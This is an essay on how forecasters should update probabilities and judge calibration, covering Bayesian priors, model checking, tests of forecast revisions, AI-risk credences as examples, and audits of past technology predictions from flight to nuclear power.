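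After four of the ten software developments arrive, the probability that she generally underrates technology rises from 10% to 41%. Her next software forecast is 31%, and her forecast for the drug rises from 13% to 18%. About a quarter of the software update carries over to the drug forecast. If she then checks ten earlier drug forecasts and finds that only one came true, her forecast for the next drug falls to 11%, because the direct evidence about drugs outweighs what she inferred from software.

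How far a forecaster's surprises in one field should move her forecasts in another depends on how strongly she assumes the fields are linked, and she can't estimate that from a record in a single field. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, the statistician George Box (1982) warns against pooling things merely because the arithmetic allows it. It can make sense to pool several varieties of wheat, or several breeds of chicken, but it is absurd to treat wheat, chickens and batches of a chemical as one group. Even successive batches of one chemical may need a different model, because each batch tends to resemble the ones made just before it. Technologies may behave like the batches. If progress in a field has sped up, a forecaster's errors from last year are more relevant than those from twenty years ago.

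Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that a forecaster cannot use a single rule to correct her probabilities for every event, unless the rule leaves them all unchanged. Suppose she is sure that the battery will go on sale in one of the next ten quarters and gives each quarter 10%. If she corrects every 10% to 25%, her probabilities add up to 250%. A correction can still work if it depends on the kind of event. A weather forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the chance of no rain from 20% to 30%. Likewise, the technology forecaster can raise the chance that a technology arrives within two years from 10% to 25%, as long as she lowers the chance that it doesn't from 90% to 75%.

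### Probabilities of zero

Cromwell's rule, the advice to avoid probabilities of zero, applies to all these methods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". If the forecaster gives the 40% rate a probability of zero, no number of arrivals can change her mind. If she gives it a probability of one in a million, five independent lists with four arrivals each make that rate more likely than not.

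People are more likely to leave a possibility out than to assign it 0%, but the effect is the same. The forecaster who considers only rates of 10% and 40%, for instance, has given no probability to 20%. If the true rate is 20%, a long record will make her almost certain that it is 10%, because 10% fits such a record slightly better than 40% does.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that Bayesian updating can only move belief among the possibilities in the prior. If the truth isn't among them, belief usually gathers on the possibility that fits the data best, which may still describe the world poorly. More data won't fix this, and the forecaster's growing confidence makes the problem harder to notice.

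A Beta distribution avoids that gap because it includes every rate between 0% and 100%, but a very firm one is nearly as rigid as a prior of zero. With Beta(1000, 9000), four arrivals in ten move the forecast from 10% to 10.03%. The Beta model also assumes that all the developments share one rate and that this rate stays the same over time, so it can't represent progress that is speeding up.

### When to reject the model

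Box thought scientists need a separate kind of inference to catch such failures. In what he called "estimation", a scientist assumes her model is right and works out what the data imply. In "criticism", she asks whether the data look like something the model would produce. She can use Bayes' rule for estimation, but she can't tell from the posterior alone that the model is wrong.

Box's check uses the probabilities that the model gives to every possible result before the data arrive. Once the result is known, the scientist adds up the probabilities of all results that were no more likely than that one. A very small total casts doubt on the model. In Box's example, the prior has an average success rate of 20% and carries as much weight as 20 past cases, and the experiment has ten trials. Three successes give a total of 0.42, which is no cause for concern. Eight successes give 0.0013. Bayes'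 rule would still produce an estimate of about 40%, but that matches neither the prior's 20% nor the 80% observed. Box concluded that such a result calls the prior into question.

Under the technology forecaster's Beta(1, 9) prior, the probability of four or more arrivals in ten is 5.4%. That is unusual, but not enough to abandon the model, so she can reasonably update to 25%. Under Beta(10, 90), the probability is 1.8%, so the forecaster who moves least, from 10% to 12.7%, has more reason to suspect that her model is wrong. If eight had arrived, the probability of at least that many would be only 0.06% even under the loosely held Beta(1, 9) prior, and the forecaster should look for a new model before trusting the 45% in the table.

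A failed check doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. *Comment* (2008), a short article on checking hierarchical models, distinguishes two cases. The data may be surprising at every rate the model allows, which means the assumptions about how the data arise are wrong, or they may fit a rate to which the prior gave very low probability. The article recommends checking for the first problem before the second, since a conflict with the prior means little if the rest of the model is wrong.

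To tell whether a single rate is the wrong assumption, the forecaster has to look at which developments arrived, because any number of arrivals from zero to ten fits some rate. Suppose that five of her ten developments were software, and that all four arrivals were software. If every development had the same chance of arriving, four arrivals would all be software only 2.4% of the time, so she should consider separate rates for software and hardware. She should be more cautious if she noticed the pattern only afterwards because, as Box observed, people can find some pattern in almost any set of facts.

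Gelman and Shalizi describe how a check of this kind changed their research on American voters. They began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so they let the effect vary and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. They discovered this by comparing the model with the data, without calculating the probability that either model was true. In another study, on the redrawing of electoral districts, they rejected their first model before they had specified an alternative, and the way it failed suggested what to try next.

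Some Bayesians object that a forecaster should never reject a model on its own. She should instead list the alternatives, give each a prior, and let the evidence shift belief among them. That works well when she can name the alternatives, as with the rates of 10% and 40%. Box replied that the approach assumes scientists already know every possible explanation, which leaves no room for discovery. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve this, because she would need to know how probable four arrivals are under a theory that nobody has thought of.

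Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent forecaster who learns each result as she goes must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. She can expect this because she plans to keep adjusting her forecasts towards the eventual frequency. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, for example, she gives the first development a 10% chance. If it arrives, she gives the next one 18%, and if it doesn't, 9%. But she is also certain of the model that tells her how to adjust. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a paper on machine learning, notes that such a forecaster can learn about the events from her poor calibration, but it will never lead her to change how she makes inferences.

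This certainty troubled Dawid because it breaks Cromwell's rule. A coherent forecaster has to give poor calibration a probability of zero, even though real forecasters are often poorly calibrated. If she turns out to be poorly calibrated, she can't respond by updating. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that such a failure discredits her whole set of probabilities, since something she was certain would happen did not. Like Box, Dawid would then have her revise or replace the model.

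He doubted that any coherent set of probabilities could stay calibrated whatever happened, but left the question open. Oakes (1985) proved that none can. For example, if it snowed on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow was below 50%, any forecaster's low forecasts would be too low and her high forecasts too high. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) strengthens the result by showing that any given method fails on most possible sequences of weather, in a topological sense of "most". This doesn't mean that most real forecasts are badly calibrated, because real weather doesn't respond to forecasts in this way. Belot accepts that the result poses no special problem for practical statisticians. He directs it at people who think that rationality requires coherence, because coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated, even when they know that calibration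 is rare among the possible sequences.

The forecaster who wrote down all ten numbers in January can avoid most of this difficulty. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent person who gets no results between forecasts expects to be well calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. A forecaster with a Beta prior doesn't regard them as independent, because each result would be evidence about the rate behind the others. She can therefore doubt her calibration from the start and move from 10% to 25% by Bayes' rule alone. She needs to depart from the rule only when the results give her reason to doubt the Beta model itself.

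Overall calibration is a weak test of that model. Dawid shows that someone who uses Laplace's rule to forecast rain will end up well calibrated whenever the frequency of rain settles down, even if rainy days come in clusters that her model ignores. A sharper test is to check her calibration only on days that follow a rainy day. The technology forecaster can likewise decide in advance to score separately the forecasts she makes just after a surprise. If the developments in those forecasts happen much more often than the rest, a single fixed rate is the wrong model, and adding more cases to her Beta distribution won't correct it.

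## Is it irrational to be surprised repeatedly in the same direction?

A forecaster can move steadily in one direction, or make a long run of errors on the same side, without reasoning badly at any point. If she raises her estimate for the new battery every month, from 10% to 12%, 15% and then 19%, critics may say she should have noticed the trend and jumped straight to the end of it. That criticism is sometimes right, but only if she could have known beforehand that her forecasts were too low on average.

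### Conservation of expected evidence

Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this rule in two lines. If H is the claim and E is the evidence she might see, then:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

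The second line is the average of her two possible posteriors.

In the battery example, the laboratory's report raised the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 40%. Suppose she had expected such a report with 60% probability if the battery was going to be on time and 10% if it wasn't. Her overall probability of seeing the report would then have been 15%. Without the report, her estimate would have dropped to 4.7%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 15% × 40% + 85% × 4.7%, or 10%, the same as her original estimate.

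So before the news came, she was 85% sure that her estimate was about to fall, and she was right not to lower it in advance, because the small likely fall balanced a large unlikely rise. The Alignment Forum page misleadingly advises anyone who can anticipate the direction of an update to make it immediately. Its equation supports that advice only for the average update. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that people who confuse the likely direction of an update with its average expect good forecasts to wander up and down at random, and so distrust forecasters who move steadily one way. He points out that lopsided possibilities like these are typical for questions about whether something will happen by a certain date.

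### Carlsmith on growing worry about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that when a company released a stronger model, such as GPT-4, many people became much more worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. This made sense for anyone who hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but some people, including Carlsmith, had. If someone is confident that much stronger AI is coming, and knows that seeing it will worry her more, she should be more worried already.

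He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". If it was, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it wasn't, at 10%. Her probability should therefore already be 42%. But while the model is still abstract to her, she might say 10%, or guess that even a scary model would raise her probability only to 20%. Someone could exploit that guess by getting her to agree now to sell a ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be scary. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe, so she expects to value it at $20 and takes the deal. If the model is scary and her probability rises to 50%, she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

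Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if such AI were built. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant once he was facing such a machine, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

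Carlsmith's argument depends on trusting one's later judgement. Someone afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to think it more likely now. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, though he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic can reasonably disagree, since a vivid demonstration of AI might frighten people more than it should.

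He also uses an example from Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, to show when someone should expect to become more worried. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. She thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. She is also 80% sure that she will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which will raise the risk to 10%. The missing sign would not justify a rise to 50%. Someone is in the same position if they think that AGI is likely, that it carries a small risk, and that nobody can tell in advance whether the risk is real. They should expect their worry to rise as AGI gets closer and to fall if it arrives safely.

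Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. If a forecaster said 0.1% last year and now thinks the evidence supports 10%, she should say 10% and admit she was wrong, rather than lower her new estimate to look consistent.

### How much a belief can be expected to rise

The rule also limits large changes. Someone who gives a claim a 10% probability should expect at most a 20% chance of ever raising it to 50%, even briefly. She should expect half of the claims that reach 50% to be true. So if more than 20% of the claims she starts at 10% reached 50%, more than 10% of the claims she started with would be true, and she should have started higher. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, people should assign at most a 1/x chance to a probability growing x times larger.

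The forecaster who gives ten developments a 10% chance each should therefore expect, on average, no more than two of those probabilities ever to reach 50%. If her forecasts are sound and the developments are independent, the chance that five or more reach 50% is at most 3.3%. Unlike a count of arrivals, this check includes developments that came close and then failed.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that she will see much stronger AI by 2030, and would then put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. By the same arithmetic, her estimate today must be at least 27% to be consistent.

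When a probability is small, there is hardly any limit on how confident a forecaster can be that it will fall. A forecaster at 10% can be almost 95% sure that she will at some point drop to 5%, because most claims at 10% are false and evidence against them tends to accumulate. So if a sceptic's probabilities for a long list of implausible claims mostly drift upwards, that is much more suspicious than if they mostly drift downwards.

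The limit is strictest for very small probabilities. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. Thorstad should therefore think there is at most a one in ten thousand chance that his estimate will ever rise above 0.2%. But Carlsmith is wary of pressing people too hard on such numbers. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has grown by a factor of ten billion without any new evidence, but neither number was a considered belief.

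### When a steady trend is correct

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a forum post, responds to the advice that someone whose worry about AI is rising steadily should go straight to the end of the trend. In its example, either AI destroys humanity or someone discovers how to make it safe at some random time. Each year without a discovery raises the risk slightly, but a discovery would cut it to almost nothing.

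For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody finds a solution and a 70% chance that someone does, spread evenly over ten years. After five years without a solution, the chance that nobody finds one is 46%, and after nine it is 81%. The forecaster raised her estimate every year and was right to do so each time. At the start, she had a 37% chance of reaching 81%, which is the highest chance that the limit on large changes allows.

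The same thing happens in reverse when a technology fails to arrive. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly at five percentage points per year. After five years without the event, 25 of those points have been ruled out. That leaves 25 points for the next five years and 50 points for the event not happening within the ten years, so the probability that it happens in the remaining five years is 25/75, or 33%.

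| Quiet years so far | Chance that the event still happens within the ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 0% |

Half the time, nothing happens and the forecaster lowers her estimate ten years in a row. If she had cut her estimate to zero after five years, she would have ignored a one-in-three chance that the event would still happen. She will look especially foolish if it happens in the ninth year, after her estimates have moved away from the truth for eight years, but nobody with the same information could have done better.

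According to the post, people should still sometimes update all the way, such as when the only obstacle behind a doubt is gone. A sceptic who doubted the laundry robot only because it lacked a suitable gripper shouldn't reduce that doubt a few points at a time after an engineer builds one.

A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* adds that a steady upward trend in someone's estimates can also mean they have already raised them too far. Suppose the forecaster hears several colleagues say, one after another, that the battery will succeed, and raises her estimate each time. If they have all read the same report, she has counted it repeatedly and should lower her estimate. She can't tell from the trend alone whether she has updated too little or too much.

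Another commenter's median date for advanced AI had moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, with most of the big changes in the same direction. The commenter had initially given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving along their existing trend. Continued improvement therefore justifies some movement towards earlier dates. But removing a 30% doubt can multiply the probability of advanced AI by a given date by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so it can't fully explain a probability that has tripled.

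### Errors seen afterwards and errors predicted beforehand

Almost anyone's errors can look one-sided in hindsight. If the battery goes on sale, every probability below 100% that the forecaster gave it will look too low, including all twelve of her monthly updates. But those updates all forecast the same outcome, so they don't count as twelve separate mistakes.

The staff of the US Federal Reserve are a less obvious example. Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, found that the staff's forecasts for one to four quarters ahead overestimated economic growth during recessions. But economists date recessions after the fact, so the staff couldn't have lowered their forecasts to account for a recession they didn't yet know was coming.

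The economist Paul Samuelson had less of an excuse. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, describes how his textbook projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Later editions repeated the 1961 graph but moved the date later each time, and by 1980 it was between 2002 and 2012. After a few editions, a reader could have guessed which way the date would move next.

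Expected dates often move later for good reasons. In the ten-year example, if the event happens at all, its average date is initially the end of year 5, but after five years without the event it moves to the middle of year 8. The possibility of an early arrival balances that delay. Samuelson's forecast had no such balance, because the Soviet economy was never likely to pull ahead suddenly.

### Testing revisions for a pattern

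Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, shows how to check for predictable errors without knowing what news the forecaster received. He calls a forecast "weakly efficient" if it makes full use of the information in past forecasts. To test this, a researcher collects successive forecasts of the same outcome and checks that neither the next revision nor the final error is correlated with earlier revisions. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is absorbing news too slowly.

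Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positive correlations between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Messina and colleagues use a version of the test that looks at errors:

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − previous forecast)

For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero, apart from chance. If a isn't zero, her forecasts are too high or too low on average. A positive b means she revises too little, and a negative b means she revises too much. For example, suppose she lowers her forecast for the battery's price from $100 to $90. If a is zero and b is 0.5, she should expect the price to be $5 lower than her new forecast, at $85.

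Messina and colleagues found no sign that Federal Reserve staff revised their forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation too little, and found a few cases in which they revised too much. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) note in *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* that researchers often find correlated revisions, but that the correlation can be positive or negative. Nordhaus's finding that forecasters move too slowly therefore does not hold in general.

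The test can also go wrong if a researcher leaves out some of the outcomes. In the ten-year example, a researcher who studied only the technologies that never arrived would find that every fall in probability followed another fall, and would wrongly conclude that a perfect forecaster was irrational. The pattern disappears on average once the study includes the technologies that did arrive, for which her probability rose to 100%.

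### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test designed for probabilities. It starts from the idea that people should change their minds only as much as they learn. They define two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. When a probability changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, the average value of q is p, so the average of that expression is zero.

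In the ten-year example, the forecaster starts at 50% and ends up certain, so her average movement has to be 0.25. If nothing happens, her ten small downward steps add up to only 0.03. If the event happens, the sudden jump brings the total to 0.47 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 0.25. If we saw only a quiet decade, she would seem to have become certain with far too little movement. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin prove, a single record of very small steps can't show that someone updates badly.

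Large swings are easier to call irrational. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.69 in movement, whatever evidence she receives. A change of one percentage point adds only 0.0001, so she could expect to make up to 2,500 such changes before she learns the answer. This supports the claim in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that changing an estimate by one point in most weeks can be reasonable.

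Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' predictions moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. These forecasters typically changed their minds too much, while the advice to "update all the way" assumes that people change their minds too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, roughly passed the test for sports events once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

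The movement test is much worse at detecting a bad starting point. In one simulation, a person starts every question at 60% when she should start at 50%, then interprets all later evidence correctly. Even with 100 questions, the test flagged her only 6% of the time, about as often as it would wrongly flag a perfect forecaster. A simpler test, which checks whether her probabilities drift up or down on average, flagged her 52% of the time with 100 questions but only 11% with ten. A sceptic whose priors are somewhat too low could therefore go through several short lists of technologies before anyone could detect the error from her revisions.

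### Slow trends and rational learners

Even a perfect Bayesian can make errors in the same direction for decades, as Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) show in *Learning About the Long Run*. They studied professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt from 1981 to 2019. Forecasts for a year ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high on average, and each error tended to be in the same direction as the one before.

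To see whether this had to be a failure of reasoning, they simulated a forecaster who uses Bayes' rule. Interest rates in the simulation have one component that changes permanently and another that returns to normal. The forecaster sees only the total and has to learn how much of each change will last. She starts in 1951 thinking that large permanent changes are unlikely, which was reasonable because the United States had mostly been on a gold or silver standard and rates had been stable. She then underestimated how long the rise in rates during the 1960s and 1970s would last, and later how long the fall after the early 1980s would last. Her forecasts had the same main errors as the real ones.

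The forecaster learns slowly because a year of ups and downs is weak evidence of where rates will be in twenty years. Farmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true pattern. A forecaster who began by expecting changes to fade too quickly repeatedly erred in the same direction. One who expected changes to last too long tended to err in alternating directions, and one whose initial beliefs centred on the truth showed neither pattern. After 70 years of data, the learners were still far from the truth.

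Repeated surprise in the same direction doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, which concerns an average over all the worlds a forecaster thinks possible. If the actual world has more lasting change than she thought likely, her forecasts can move the same way for decades, even though she couldn't have expected them to. A battery price forecaster could be in this position if she keeps treating each fall as partly temporary.

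Slow learning is a limited excuse. Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the real forecasters' errors, so their result shows only that rational people could have made those errors. They also note that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats often, as the weather does. A forecaster who gets hundreds of results a year can't blame decades of one-sided error on slow learning.

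A forecaster can also reason correctly from a poor prior and still make errors that a simple rule would reduce. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested many of the biases that economists had reported in forecasts. They estimated each bias using only data available at the time, corrected the next forecast, and checked whether the correction helped. Most corrections, however, would have made the forecasts worse. Croushore (2025) likewise found it difficult to improve growth forecasts in real time by correcting for their apparent failure to account for monetary policy.

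Interest-rate forecasts were an exception. They were too high so consistently that Eva and Winkler could improve them by subtracting the average past error. Eva and Winkler note that this bias may come from the slow learning that Farmer and colleagues describe. If so, the errors were understandable, but the forecasters could still have made better forecasts.

### Could she have named the next error in advance?

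A forecaster can apply the same standard to her own record. Before she sees the next set of results, she should write down whether she expects her forecasts to be too high or too low on average. She needs to consider the average because the direction of a single error is often predictable. If she gives an event a 10% chance, she is 90% sure that her forecast will prove too high. That isn't a fault in the forecast, because when such an event does happen, her forecast is too low by a much larger amount.

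A forecaster who expects her forecasts to be too low on average should raise them until she no longer expects this. If she can't say whether they will be too low or too high, her past errors may have come from bad luck, a shared cause or a trend that nobody could yet have recognised.

Other people may also notice her bias before she does, so she should test a correction that doesn't depend on how she feels. If four of the ten developments on her first list arrived, she could record a corrected forecast of 25% beside each 10% on her next list of ten, then compare their squared errors. If three of the new developments arrive, the correction reduces the total squared error from 2.50 to 2.13. If only one arrives, it increases the total from 0.90 to 1.13. One list proves little, but if the correction keeps reducing the error on new lists and she still says 10%, she can no longer claim that she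 couldn't have foreseen the next error.

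## How often have technologies judged implausible arrived?

Nobody has a reliable figure. Researchers who checked old forecasts that a technology would arrive have found success rates from 14% to 76%, depending largely on how strictly they graded. But hardly anyone has counted how many of the technologies that experts dismissed later arrived. Most people rely instead on a few famous quotations, which can mislead even when they are genuine.

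### Powered flight, nuclear energy and spaceflight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American scientists of his day, predicted that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect. On 22 October 1903 he published a physical argument for this view, which a newspaper summarised in *The Prospects for Flying*. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after he published this argument.

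His geometry was right, but the Wrights weren't building an enlarged copy of a smaller machine. A wing's lift rises with the square of its speed, and petrol engines had become light enough to provide the speed needed.

Newcomb's most quoted remark is that "no possible combination" of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* criticized him for it once pilots were crossing America. People who repeat the remark tend to overlook the word "known". According to the quotation site Today in Science History, he also thought it quite likely, in his October 1903 article, that people in the 20th century would discover natural forces that let them fly between continents faster than a bird. He never said that people would not fly, but he was still wrong, because the Wrights needed no new force.

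In 1908, Wilbur Wright told a French flying club that he had said to his brother in 1901, after a disappointing season with their gliders, that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, found that the published figures for lift were wrong, and flew in 1903. Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to the report in *The Times*, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about that method, but reading the report prompted the physicist Leo Szilard to look for another. He soon thought of a chain reaction,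 in which an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, which then strike other atoms.

Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, he wanted physicists to take the idea seriously. He later recalled that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's own team produced the first chain reaction in December 1942. His estimate may still have been sensible, since one in ten events given a ten per cent chance should happen. Rutherford had given no number, so nobody can score his forecast in the same way.

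Spaceflight had several prominent doubters besides Woolley, the astronomer who called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime military research, told a Senate committee that nobody could build a rocket to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city. He thought this would remain impossible for many years and wished the public would leave it out of their thinking. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and launched Sputnik on a version of the same rocket that October. The missile test came almost twelve years after Bush's testimony, which is arguably "many years", so he was more accurate about the timing than he was wise to advise ignoring the idea.

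Woolley's remark also looks different in context, because he went on to say that nobody would ever put up enough money and that astronomers would learn more if governments spent the money on telescopes. His mistake was partly about politics, since he didn't foresee how much two rival governments would pay to get to space first.

Some of the best-known quotations are not genuine. Charles Duell, the head of the US patent office, is supposed to have said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. No one has found the remark in anything he wrote or said, though a British humour magazine printed the line as a joke that year. Thomas Watson of IBM is supposed to have said that there was a world market for about five computers. The story probably comes from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine on a sales trip but received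 18.

### Technologies that did not come on time

Even a list of genuine quotations can't show how often sceptics are wrong, because it leaves out the sceptics who were right. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists soon rejected the claim and were right to do so, but such lists don't include their remarks. A forecaster who learns only from these lists makes the same mistake as the one who remembered the four technologies that arrived and forgot the 36 that never did.

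Confident predictions that a technology will arrive have also been wrong. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had put in, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times that output from the grid, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

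Forecasters later made the opposite mistake about nuclear fission, the process that Rutherford failed to foresee. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Someone who had learned from Rutherford's "moonshine" remark to trust optimists about nuclear power would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

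Flying cars and supersonic airliners failed because too few customers bought them, not because engineers couldn't build them. American regulators certified Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, in 1956, but he found too few buyers for mass production and built only about half a dozen. In the 1960s airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes. Only 14 entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003. Passengers liked the speed, but Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

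A sceptic could therefore have been wrong about the Aerocar as a machine and right about it as a product. To judge her forecast, we need to know whether she doubted that anyone could build it, that it would work reliably, or that ordinary people would use it.

### Audits of old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) audits a whole set of predictions, good and bad, that Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. Technical expertise helped little, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

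Wise's result is the most direct evidence against a general preference for scepticism. But people rarely predict that something will stay the same unless someone else has suggested that it might change, so the result provides little evidence about the many odd proposals that nobody bothered to deny.

Enthusiasts can be as badly calibrated as sceptics. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight panellists grade the forecasts on a five-point scale, and they judged fewer than half to be both good and timely. The panel gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts into people's homes, and its lowest marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

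Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the success rate at about 45% and works out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their main list. They called the innovations on a second, "less likely" list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5:1 in favour, or 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a higher probability. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he grants that they were ambiguous about whether they were making predictions at all.

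Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in other fields. He suggested that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar gap in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the accuracy of 81 forecasts for 2020, drawn from five works of the 1990s, including a novel. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%.

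Japan has the longest series of forecasts to check. Since 1971 its government has run a "Delphi" survey about every five years, in which experts estimate when hundreds of developments will happen, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come about. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) examined 1,596 topics, mostly from the next two surveys, and again found about 70%.

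### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the auditors counted as a success. Their own figures show how much a stricter rule matters.

| Set of forecasts | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's first survey, after about 20 years | 64% at least partly realised | 28% fully realised |
| Japan's fifth survey, after about 20 years | 68% at least partly realised | 10% fully realised |
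| Military forecasts for 2020 | 89% pointed to promising research | 76% average accuracy |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47%, leaving out ambiguous cases | 40%, counting them as misses |
| Isaac Asimov | 44%, leaving out ambiguous cases | 35%, counting them as misses |
| Robert Heinlein | 32%, leaving out ambiguous cases | 28%, counting them as misses |

The Japanese figures come from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The mix of topics changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't mean that the experts got worse. Short-term forecasts made up 24% of the topics in the first survey but only 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often whether a technology would be in widespread use, and the assessors tended to call such topics partly realised.

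How strictly a study judges timing matters just as much. The Japanese assessors didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because they often couldn't say exactly when a development had happened. Kott and Perconti contrast their own 76% with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast could miss by six years and still count as a success. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. They also left out vague forecasts and removed caveats such as "if research goes well".

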